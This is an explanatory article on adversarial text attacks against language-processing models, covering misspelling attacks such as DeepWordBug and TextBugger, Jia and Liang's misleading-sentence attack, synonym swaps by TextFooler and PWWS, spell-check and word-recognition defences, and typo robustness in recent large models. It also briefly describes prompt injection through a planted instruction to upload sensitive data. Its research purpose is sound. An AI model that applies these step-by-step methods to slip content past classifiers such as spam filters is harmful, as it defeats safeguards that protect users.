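# Adversarial text examples: hand-written perturbations and automatic generation

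## What an adversarial text example is and how one is made

An adversarial text example is text that someone has altered so that a language-processing model gets it wrong but a human reader would still get it right. Researchers call the model under attack the victim model. Spammers can use such texts to get past the classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) that often filter email. Researchers make them to find a model's weaknesses and to train it on its own mistakes. Early attacks on spam filters date from 2004, according to a taxonomy by NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples against neural networks.

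A sentiment classifier built on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, rated the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. TextFooler, an attack program that Jin and colleagues published in 2019, replaced "perfect" with "spotless", and the classifier then rated the review negative with 100% confidence. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) use this example in *TextAttack* to introduce their open-source toolkit of the same name, which rebuilds 16 published attacks from a common set of parts.

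### Why text has no invisible change

The idea came to text from image recognition. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, illustrates it with a picture of a pig. After an attacker adds faint noise, the picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it an airliner. An image is a grid of numbers, and software can change each one by an amount too small to see. Text can't be changed this gradually, because nothing lies halfway between "a" and "b". The smallest possible edit adds, deletes or swaps a whole character, which a reader can in principle see.

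*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes one literal exception, an attack that inserts zero-width characters or swaps letters for look-alikes, so that the text looks the same on screen but the computer receives different codes. Most attacks change the wording instead, so they need some other standard for which changes are harmless.

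The size of an edit is a poor test of whether the result is an adversarial example. As Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room*, changing one word can alter a sentence's meaning, readability and correct classification. If someone adds "not" to a glowing review and reverses its meaning, a classifier that changes its answer is right to do so. Attackers therefore have to specify which kind of similarity they mean. Some keep the text looking almost the same, changing it by only a typo or two. Others preserve the meaning, for example by replacing "perfect" with "spotless".

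### Goal, edits, constraints and search

A companion paper by the group behind the toolkit, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, puts the definition into symbols. Let *F* be the victim model and *x* an input that it answers correctly, with *y* as the correct answer. The attacker looks for a changed text *x′* that satisfies two conditions:

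- *F*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, so the victim model's answer is now wrong;
- *C*ᵢ(*x*, *x′*) is true for every *i* from 1 to *n*, where each *C*ᵢ is a yes-or-no test that compares the changed text with the original.

The first condition works only if *y* is still the correct answer for *x′*, a property known as label validity. Attackers usually try to ensure this by preserving the text's meaning, which mostly succeeds. Morris and colleagues give a counterexample in which the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, and replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer.

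Any attack of this type has four parts. The first is the goal, which defines success. For a classifier, the goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Other victim models need other goals. Roth and colleagues describe an attack on an English-to-German translation model whose goal was to get "22°C" into the output; changing "100°F" to "102°F" in "Save me it's over 100°F" was enough. The second part is a set of possible edits, such as "swap a word for a listed synonym". The third is the constraints, which are the tests *C*ᵢ. A strict test of meaning would reject the "102°F" sentence. The fourth is the search, which decides which edits to try and in what order.

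TextFooler's goal is to make the victim model give any wrong label. Its possible edits are swaps between words that are close together in an embedding, a table that gives each word a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. Its constraints require the two words to be close enough and the same part of speech, and the original and edited sentences to score as similar overall. Its search is greedy. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far each deletion lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer. It then works down the ranking, keeps the replacement that lowers confidence most at each word, and stops when the answer changes.

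The search matters because there are too many combinations of edits to try them all. A 19-word review with ten permitted replacements for each word has about 6 × 10¹⁹ possible versions.

### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds and show a violation of each by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

An adversarial version of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" may have to satisfy several constraints. A constraint on meaning rules out changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day". A constraint on grammar rules out "Shall I compares thee", even though a reader would understand it. An overlap constraint limits how many characters may differ, often through edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. It rules out "Shall I conpp$haaare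 thee to a 5umm3r's day?", though a patient reader can recover the line. A non-suspicion constraint requires the text to look unaltered. It rules out "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?", which keeps the meaning and the grammar, because Shakespeare never used the word "gonna".

An attacker's goal determines which of these constraints matter. A student trying to get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. Someone who uploads a pirated PDF can ignore non-suspicion, since the people who download it know that the file has been tampered with and do not care. Non-suspicion also depends on the setting, because a sentence that passes in a child's homework may stand out in an academic paper. Attacks that misspell words keep the edit distance small but sacrifice grammar, while attacks that paraphrase preserve grammar but allow a larger edit distance.

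In practice, software applies an approximation of each test. TextFooler tests whether the meaning is preserved by checking whether a similarity score passes a cut-off, but the human judges Morris and colleagues asked did not, on average, agree that the meaning had survived.

### Three jobs that a program can take over

An adversarial text can be partly hand-crafted and partly automatic, because making one involves separate tasks and a program can take over one without the others. These tasks include writing a list of possible edits and choosing among them. Some attacks instead involve writing the entire text from scratch.

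Synonym attacks automate only the choice of which words to swap. Several take their replacements from WordNet or HowNet, reference databases of word meanings that existed long before the attack. A person decided that synonyms were the permitted edit, the list is the same for every victim model, and the program finds which swaps on the list do damage. The division is a little less clear when the replacements are neighbours in a word embedding, because software compiles the list, but a person still sets the rule and the list still exists before the attack begins. The literature's labels hide this distinction. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) counts synonym substitution among "manual perturbations" and separates it from methods that use generative models.

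| Kind of attack | Possible edits come from | Choice among them | Wording of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written example | a person | a person | a person |
| Hand-written rule, applied everywhere | a person | none | the original, edited |
| Synonym attack | a list fixed in advance | search | the original, edited |
| Masked language model | a model that reads the context | search | the original, edited |
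| Learned generator | no list | the model | the model |

A masked language model has learned to fill in hidden words from the words around them, so it can propose replacements that suit the sentence. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) further trains such a model against a particular victim model, rewarding replacements that lower the victim's confidence in the correct answer while keeping the sentence similar in meaning. It still uses the older selection method of ranking words by influence and then searching greedily. On natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the method cut the accuracy of BERT classifiers to about 2% within 20 queries. One successful attack replaced a full stop with the letter "g", so that a sentence ended in "peopleg", which shows that more automation does not guarantee more natural text.

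Learned generators, at the far end of the scale, are models that write the changed text themselves. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the four-part scheme fits them badly because there is no list of edits to search. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) presents two pipelines in which a large language model writes the adversarial text, and contrasts them with static methods such as typos, synonym swaps and blind paraphrasing.

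Hand-written rules differ from hand-written examples, though writers on the subject often confuse them. A rule is an edit that a person specifies in advance and a program can then apply many times, while an example is a single text that a person wrote. Rules can take a lot of work to write. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) describes an attack on reading-comprehension models that adds a misleading sentence to the input and needs about 50 manually defined rules just to put that sentence into declarative form. A program can also use examples of human writing. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) extracts more than 600,000 character-level alterations that people made in ordinary writing, without intending them as rules, and lets an attack use them.

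### Access, queries and success

An attacker's options depend on how much they can see of the victim model. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would affect the error. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can usually only query it, which means sending it an input and looking at the output. Some black-box attackers see confidence scores with the answer, which TextFooler needs to rank words. Others see only the label, which makes the search much harder.

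The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which it finds an adversarial example. The toolkit's documentation describes a run on 200 film reviews. The victim model misclassified 43 of them before any attack, so the program attacked only the remaining 157 and succeeded on 128, a success rate of 81.5%. The model still classified the other 29 correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5% of the original 200. The attack changed 15.5% of the words and needed 32.7 queries on average.

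An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing its search budget and constraints. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran their search for up to 512 steps with 256 candidate texts per step, and warn that smaller budgets can make models look more robust than they are. Constraints can matter even more. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's search on the same BERT classifier of film reviews under two sets of constraints, and the success rate fell from 91.1% with the original constraints to 10.6% with stricter ones. A new attack with a higher success rate may therefore have a better search, or only looser constraints.

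Success is also harder to define when the victim model writes free text, because there is no fixed list of undesirable outputs, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. Tamber and colleagues therefore prefer to study models that score texts, where an attack succeeds if, say, an irrelevant passage outranks a relevant one.

Prompt injection stretches the definition furthest. It is text placed in a model's input to try to make the model follow someone else's instructions. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives the example of an email or webpage with a planted instruction to upload sensitive data to an outside server. There may be no original text to stay close to, which makes constraints on meaning and overlap hard to apply. OpenAI's training scenarios instead specify which part of the input the attacker controls, such as a webpage banner or the body of an email, and what counts as a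 successful attack.

### Two claims for automatic generation

People who favour automatic generation claim that its examples are harder to detect. *From Insight to Exploit* describes its texts as natural in appearance and close in meaning to the originals, unlike those produced by static edits. There is reason to be cautious about this claim, because *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) had already described synonym substitution as harder for both software and people to detect than other attacks.

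The claim would gain support if readers shown a mix of altered and unaltered texts did no better than chance at telling them apart, and if detection software missed machine-written attacks more often than rule-made ones. The comparison has to include only altered texts that keep their original correct label, since a fluent text with a different correct answer is not an adversarial example. The claim would lose support if detectors caught both kinds equally well, or if the attacks became fluent only by changing the meaning. Some evidence already suggests that the claim doesn't hold for all automatic attacks. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and fluent text usually scores low. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), automatic attacks that work token by token (a token is a word or a piece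 of one) often produced text with very high perplexity, which a simple filter should catch.

The other claim is that automatic examples are more useful for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples with the correct answers attached. OpenAI argues that people who attack its models on purpose, known as red-teamers, find valuable failures but cannot produce the volume and diversity that training needs. Its attacking model, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, against 13% for human red-teamers. This does not show that GPT-Red's examples are better for training, because training on a strong attack might teach a model only to resist that attack.

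To settle whether automatic or hand-made examples are better for training, researchers could train one copy of a model on each and test both against attacks that neither has met. Automatic examples are better if the copy trained on them resists more of these attacks, including attacks by people, without losing accuracy on ordinary text. Such tests are scarce. Tamber and colleagues observe that researchers rarely check whether training against one attack protects against another, a property called robustness transfer. *Perturbations in the Wild* presents the most direct challenge to automatic examples. Its classifier, trained on alterations collected from human writing, beat Perspective API, a commercial comment-scoring service, by 3% to 14% in precision on text that people had altered. However, Perspective API is an off-the-shelf product, not a model trained on machine-made attacks.

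## Misspellings and added sentences

Two well-known kinds of hand-written rule exploit opposite weaknesses. Misspelling words in the text works on oversensitive models, which react to changes that preserve the meaning. Adding a misleading sentence without changing the existing words works on overstable models, which fail to react to changes that alter the meaning. Jia and Liang (2017) use these terms in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*.

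### Five ways to misspell a word

Typists also make most of the usual edits by accident, except for look-alike characters, which people mostly choose on purpose.

| Edit | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | an extra letter or a space enters the word | "computer" → "comnputer", "foolish" → "f oolish" |
| Deletion | a letter disappears | "computer" → "compter" |
| Swap | two neighbouring letters trade places | "computer" → "comptuer" |
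| Keyboard typo | a neighbouring key replaces the right one | "noise" → "noide" |
| Look-alike | a similar-looking character replaces a letter | "foolish" → "fo0lish" |

The "computer" examples come from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), which introduces an attack called DeepWordBug. "Foolish" comes from *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), and "noise" comes from *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017).

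Attackers who want text to stay readable usually limit where they make edits. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) change only the inner letters of words and skip very common words and words under four letters. They rely on psychological studies in which people could read words with jumbled inner letters as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. Such text still slows readers down, by 11% in one experiment that Belinkov and Bisk cite.

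### Why one letter changes the input

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into units and looks up each unit's number in a fixed vocabulary. The language model receives these numbers, not the letters.

Many models of the 2010s used a vocabulary of whole words and replaced everything else with a single entry, "unknown". Gao and colleagues compare the roughly 8 billion possible strings of seven letters with vocabularies that often hold no more than 50,000 words. A random typo therefore almost never produces another word in the vocabulary. If someone types "this film has a special place in my herat", a word-level model receives "unknown" in place of the last word.

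BERT and today's large language models use word pieces instead. A common word usually has its own number, while the tokenizer breaks a rare string into several shorter pieces. One wrong letter turns a common word into a rare string, so the model receives a few odd pieces in place of a single familiar one.

Pruthi and colleagues found that misspellings reduced accuracy more in models that read word pieces or single letters than in a model that reads whole words, even though most of a misspelled word is unchanged. They let an attacker try every permitted one-character edit in a film review until one changed the classifier's answer. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% for a word-level model, from 70.3% to 32.6% for a letter-level model, and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT, which reads word pieces.

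The explanation is the number of different inputs the attacker can produce. A word-level model receives nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same input, "unknown", so trying a second misspelling gains nothing. A model that works on word pieces or letters receives a different input each time, so the attacker can keep trying misspellings until one causes an error.

### Typos in translation

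Belinkov and Bisk broke translation systems without searching for the most damaging changes. They either swapped two letters in every word of four or more letters or put one keyboard typo in every word. They measured the results with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. A French-to-English system dropped from 42.5 to 10.5 with swaps and to 8.3 with typos. Nematus, a German-to-English system, dropped from 34.2 to 3.4 with swaps and to 0.6 with typos.

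They also collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' essays, since few people misspell every word. These mistakes replaced roughly 40% to 50% of the words in the test texts, which is still a high proportion. The French system scored 17.4 and Nematus 10.7.

Spell-checking restored only part of the translation quality lost to misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk ran texts with real mistakes through Google Translate, then replaced each mistake with the first suggestion from Google's spell checker and translated the texts again. The BLEU score for French rose from 16.7 to 21.4, compared with 43.3 for text without the mistakes. The score for Czech fell slightly, from 12.3 to 11.2, because the checker often suggested many possible word endings and the first was not reliably the right one.

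Training on misspelled text helped mostly against the same kind of misspelling. After training on keyboard typos, the French system scored 38.9 on keyboard typos, 10.6 on swaps and 16.9 on real mistakes. Training on a mixture of scrambled words, keyboard typos and real mistakes gave scores above 31 on every kind of error, but lowered the score on clean text by about five and a half points.

No system trained only on artificial errors did well on real ones, perhaps partly because the rules did not resemble human mistakes. In a sample of about 40 real German errors, 34% came from the way words sound and 32% were missing letters, and none of the artificial rules directly reproduced either kind. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) did better with a different mixture of artificial errors, recovering 20% of the BLEU lost to real mistakes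 in Czech and 50% in German. The same training made no significant difference on MTNT, another test of translation from noisy text. How well a hand-written rule prepares a system for real errors thus depends heavily on how well its author anticipated them.

### Choosing the word before misspelling it

Random typos disrupt classifiers less than they disrupt translation systems, because a classifier's prediction often depends on a few words that a random typo usually misses. DeepWordBug and TextBugger therefore identify those words before altering them.

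DeepWordBug scores each word by its effect on the victim model's confidence. One score is the change in confidence when the word is replaced with "unknown". Another, the temporal tail score, is the difference between the confidence on the text from that word to the end and the confidence on the same stretch without the word. The program then misspells the highest-scoring words in turn until it reaches its limit, which was 30 character edits in the main experiments.

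Gao and colleagues ran the attack on eight datasets of news, reviews, questions and email. With the tail score, it reduced a word-level network's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value. Misspelling randomly chosen words, with the same allowance, reduced it by 6.8%. On news articles, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3% under attack, but only to 89.3% with random misspellings. The edits were the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes from the choice of which words to misspell.

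Misspellings also pushed legitimate mail towards the spam label more easily than they disguised spam, because 70% of the "unknown" entries in the email dataset occurred in spam.

TextBugger ranks words by deleting them, the method that TextFooler later used. If *F*ᵧ is the model's confidence in the correct answer *y*, the score of the *j*-th word in a text of *m* words is

*C*(*w*ⱼ) = *F*ᵧ(*w*₁, …, *w*ₘ) − *F*ᵧ(*w*₁, …, *w*ⱼ₋₁, *w*ⱼ₊₁, …, *w*ₘ).

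It then tries five edits on each important word. It inserts a space, deletes a letter, swaps two letters, replaces a character with one that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard, or replaces the whole word with one of similar meaning. Like TextFooler, it searches greedily and checks that the edited text stays similar to the original. In one negative film review, it changed "awful" to "aw ful", "cliches" to "clichs" and "foolish" to "fo0lish", and made three other small changes. The classifier's rating went from negative with 99.8% confidence to positive with 81%.

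Li and colleagues also attacked the 2018 versions of commercial services. On long film reviews, the attack succeeded every time against Amazon's sentiment service after changing 1.2% of the words, and every time against Microsoft's after changing 5.7%. Against Google's, it succeeded on 70.1% of reviews. On the team's own classifiers, random changes to 10% of the words succeeded on fewer than 3% of reviews.

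### Repairing the spelling

Misspellings are visible, and ordinary software can undo many of them. When Gao and colleagues added an autocorrector before a news classifier, accuracy under attack rose from about 12% to 82% for inserted letters and from 15% to 77% for swaps. Deletions were harder to reverse. With two letters missing from each chosen word, accuracy reached only 34%, compared with 88% on clean text. Microsoft's spell checker cut TextBugger's success rate against Amazon's service from 100% to 20.8%. It corrected fewer than 10% of the replacement words, because a replacement such as "silly" for "foolish" contains no spelling mistake.

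Pruthi and colleagues built a more specialised repair tool, a small network that predicts the intended word before the classifier receives the text. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so swapping those inner letters doesn't change the representation. It also uses the neighbouring words. They trained it to restore film reviews altered with random insertions, deletions, swaps and keyboard typos.

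The network's vocabulary has only 10,000 words, so they tested three ways to handle a word it can't identify: leave the word as it is, pass it to a larger backup network, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a". The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, when an attacker searches for the most damaging edits.

| Protection | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
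| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Open-source spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Word recognition, unidentified words left alone | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Word recognition with backup network | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Word recognition with neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The neutral-word version misread more words than the backup network (10.6% against 6.9%) but protected BERT better, because it gave the attacker fewer distinct inputs to try. When the classifier had to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, however, the neutral word lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84%, because it replaced correctly spelled names. The attacker in these tests used the same four edits that the network had trained on, so the results don't show how well the network would handle look-alike characters.

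### Adding a false answer to a passage

Jia and Liang's attack does not touch the original wording. They worked with SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. Their main method, AddSent, writes a sentence that resembles the question but answers a different one:

1. **Alter the question.** The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with nearby words in an embedding. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
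2. **Invent a false answer.** The researchers wrote one stock answer for each of 26 types, such as a person or a place. The right answer in this example is a proper noun, for which the stock answer is "Central Park".
3. **Join them into a statement.** Hand-written grammar rules turn question and answer into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Have people correct the wording.** Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the right answer.
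5. **Append it to the passage.** The program tries each surviving version at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer.

The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%, and the highest score after the drop was 46.6%. Four of the models took 96.6% of their wrong answers from the added sentence.

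The added sentences rarely changed the right answer. Jia and Liang checked 100 cases in which one model had failed and found only one added sentence that could pass for a correct answer. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but much of the drop came from taking the worst result of several attempts, which also captures ordinary mistakes. With one randomly chosen sentence per question, people scored 89.2%.

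An ungrammatical variant, AddAny, was far more effective, lowering average F1 on four models to 6.7%. It starts with ten random common words and replaces them one at a time with other common words or words from the question, choosing those that push the model away from the right answer. The resulting gibberish would be obvious to any reader, and the search may need thousands of model queries for one question. AddAny's strings also transfer poorly between models, whereas AddSent's sentences transfer well. Strings that cut one model's F1 to 7.6% left the other three above 54%.

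AddSent's main weakness is its regularity. The false sentence always comes last, and a false person's name is always "Jeff Dean", so a model can learn to ignore the pattern without reading any better, as one did when Jia and Liang retrained it. AddSent also needs a task with a question and a passage. In a film review, an added sentence could change the correct label. A model that handles these sentences may still fail on typos, because each rule tests only the failure its author had in mind.

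### Random typos and current language models

DeepWordBug, TextBugger and AddSent were all tested on models that are now obsolete. Large language models train on far more text, including misspellings, so it is reasonable to expect typos to affect them less. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 test this with random typos, which software generates without using any information from the model. They therefore show the average harm from careless typing, and an attacker who searches for the most damaging typo could do more.

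The two most detailed studies disagree about the size of that loss. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one letter in 10% of the words of each prompt, on four tests of reading, common sense and arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with keyboard typos and to 85.8% with swaps. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" had almost no effect on the smaller models they tested, so longer prompts do not explain the loss. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, tried six kinds of keyboard error on five open models and found an average relative loss of only about 3%. The loss was 0.9% when a space was dropped and 5.9% when a letter was replaced at random.

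The studies' treatment of numbers may explain part of the gap. Hu and colleagues protected numbers from edits so that the correct answer stayed valid. In Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic tests, most failures involved damaged numbers. If a typo changes a price or a quantity, a careful reader may not be able to recover it either, in which case the result is not an adversarial example. Numbers can't explain the whole gap, though, because Google's Gemma-2-9B also lost 17 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

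Zhu and colleagues' figures also vary a good deal. For Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, with keyboard typos in 10% of words, accuracy fell by 18 points in the main experiment, by 5 in a controlled run on 500 questions and by 38 in a run on 100. When Hu and colleagues gave the models each clean question twice, 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Given this variation, small differences between typo studies deserve little weight.

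Both groups trace the harm to tokens. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy tracked the share of the question's original tokens that remained, and that extra tokens did little harm. Accuracy held up with errors in up to about 12% of words, then fell quickly, dropping 30 to 40 points on arithmetic when every word contained a mistake. Zhu and colleagues found that the fragments of a misspelled word also attract a disproportionate share of the model's attention, the mechanism that weights each part of the input. Forcing attention back to its original pattern made matters worse in three of four models, because attention then fell on the wrong fragments. Spell-checking the prompt did not reliably restore accuracy in their tests.

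They also disagree about whether reasoning helps. Hu and colleagues report that letting a model reason at length before it answers recovers nearly all the loss from typing errors. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to keyboard typos with reasoning on and 9.3 with it off.

Other measurements mostly fall between these extremes. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), heavy keyboard typos in French lowered six models' scores by 0.89 to 4.02 points, and larger models lost less. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and spacing changes lowered even the largest models' scores by several points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 dropped about as much as open models. Size doesn't guarantee robustness in Korean either. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that typos in the letters that make up a syllable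 still hurt the performance of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3.

A model's accuracy on clean text poorly predicts how well it handles noisy text. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 models recognise what a user wants. Qwen2-7B had the highest score on clean text, but typos lowered its score nearly nine times as much as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B's. Swapping neighbouring words lowered the competitive models' scores by only 2.2 points on average, and lowercase text caused no measurable drop. In *LANTERN* (2026), noise slightly improved some models' scores on certain tests, while Microsoft's Phi-4 lost almost 10% on one of them.

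Edits found by search still have a larger effect than random ones in newer models, at least in small ones. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to choose replacement tokens for GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, and compared them with random tokens at the same positions. The chosen tokens disrupted the output more in all six models they tested.

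## Synonym replacement

Spell checkers can undo misspellings but do little against synonyms, so many attacks since 2018 have replaced whole words with others of similar meaning. Such an attack needs a source of synonyms and a way to choose among them.

### Where the synonyms come from

One source of synonyms is WordNet, a database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. In *Introduction to WordNet*, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) explain that it groups words into synonym sets, each of which stands for one meaning. "Board" belongs to one set with "plank" and to another with "committee". They count two words as synonyms in a given context if swapping them there doesn't change whether the sentence is true. Miller (1995) reports in *WordNet* that only about 40% of the database's words have any synonym, and about 17% have more than one meaning. HowNet, the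 other common database, tags words with their smallest units of meaning, so "apple" has a tag for fruit and another for computers, and an attack can swap words that share a tag.

Word embeddings offer many more candidates but group synonyms with opposites. They are built from the contexts in which words appear in large collections of text, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. In GloVe, a widely used embedding, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "pricey" and "costly" but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

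Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, worked out a repair for dialogue systems, which must not confuse a cheap restaurant with an expensive one. They took 12,802 pairs of opposites and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from existing databases and moved the words' positions in the embedding to fit them. Let *d* be the distance between two words (one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers), and *d′* the distance after the adjustment. The program minimises the sum of three penalties:

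- max(0, 1 − *d′*) for each pair of opposites, which pushes them apart until the distance is at least 1;
- *d′* for each pair of synonyms, which pulls them together;
- max(0, *d′* − *d*) for each pair of words that started out as close neighbours, which keeps the rest of the embedding in place.

The adjustment takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The opposites are gone, though "afford" is not a synonym. The adjustment also raised the correlation between GloVe's similarity scores and human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58. TextFooler and the genetic attacks described below take their synonyms from embeddings adjusted in this way.

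### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) describe TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* Like TextBugger, it scores each word *w*ᵢ in a text *X* by how far deleting it lowers the confidence in the correct answer *y*:

*I*(*w*ᵢ) = *F*ᵧ(*X*) − *F*ᵧ(*X* without *w*ᵢ).

If the deletion alone changes the model's answer, the program adds the rise in confidence in the new answer, which moves that word up the ranking. The attack then proceeds as follows:

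1. Sort the words by score and drop very common ones such as "the" and "when".
2. For the highest-scoring word, collect up to 50 neighbours in the adjusted embedding with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard it if a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers, rates the new text as too unlike the old one.
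5. Query the victim model with each surviving version. If any version changes the answer, keep the one most similar to the original and stop.
6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the confidence most, provided that it lowers it at all, and move on to the next word.

In this example with invented scores, a classifier gives the review "the plot is dull and slow" P(negative) = 0.95. Deleting "dull" lowers this to 0.60, deleting "slow" lowers it to 0.80, and deleting "plot" lowers it only to 0.94. The importance scores are therefore 0.35, 0.15 and 0.01, so the program starts with "dull". Three candidates for each adjective pass the filters.

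| Text sent to the classifier | P(negative) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the plot is boring and slow | 0.91 | rejected |
| the plot is tedious and slow | 0.88 | rejected |
| the plot is drab and slow | 0.72 | kept, as the lowest of the three |
| the plot is drab and sluggish | 0.61 | rejected |
| the plot is drab and unhurried | 0.42 | changes the answer |
| the plot is drab and leisurely | 0.38 | changes the answer |

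Both "unhurried" and "leisurely" bring the score below 0.5. The program keeps whichever the encoder rates closer to the original, say "unhurried", even though "leisurely" has the lower score. It then stops, without trying to replace "plot". The attack takes 13 queries: one for the original text, six for the deletions and six for the swaps. "Unhurried" is more positive than "slow", so a small part of the change in the classifier's output is justified.

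On short film reviews, Jin and colleagues' attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words and using 166 queries on average. On long reviews it changed only 6.1% of the words but needed 1,134 queries. The attack did less well against a fake-news classifier, because it could easily make real articles look fake but had difficulty doing the reverse.

Most of the drop in accuracy depends on the ranking. When the program swapped the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still got 68.3% of the short reviews right. Removing the sentence filter made a smaller difference, lowering accuracy after the attack from 11.5% to 6.2%. In the phrase "their computer animated faces are very expressive", the filter rejected "diction" as a replacement for "expressive" but allowed "affective". The stricter rerun by Morris and colleagues showed that much of TextFooler's success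 came from such loose constraints.

### Weighting words by their best synonym

TextFooler's ranking does not account for whether an important word has useful synonyms. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents PWWS, a method that does. PWWS takes its candidate replacements from WordNet. For a name, it also considers the most frequent name of the same type (such as another place name for a place) that never appears in training texts of the correct class.

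For each word, PWWS finds the synonym that lowers the confidence in the correct answer most, and records the size of that drop, Δ*P*. It also measures the word's saliency *S*, which is the drop when "unknown" takes the word's place. The priority of word *i* is

*H*ᵢ = softmax(*S*)ᵢ × Δ*P*ᵢ,

where softmax turns the saliencies of all the words in the text into positive weights that sum to one. The program then swaps words in order of priority until the answer changes.

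The invented example shows how PWWS's replacement order can differ from TextFooler's. If the saliencies equal the drops in score from deletion, they are 0.35 for "dull", 0.15 for "slow" and zero for the common words. The weights for "dull" and "slow" are then 0.215 and 0.176, much closer together than the saliencies. If the best synonym for "dull" lowers the score by 0.23 and the best for "slow" lowers it by 0.30, the priorities are just under 0.050 for "dull" and about 0.053 for "slow". PWWS therefore starts with "slow", the less important word, because it has the better replacement.

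Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with ranking by saliency alone, using the same synonyms. Against a convolutional network (a type of classifier that looks at short runs of words) on long film reviews, PWWS cut accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5% by replacing 3.8% of the words. Ranking by saliency alone cut it to 9.6% but replaced 14.4% of the words. The difference in words replaced was much smaller against a second network, at 3.4% for PWWS and 4.7% for saliency alone. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, which had ten possible topics instead of two sentiments, PWWS replaced 35.1% of the words, and another network still classified 53% of the questions correctly.

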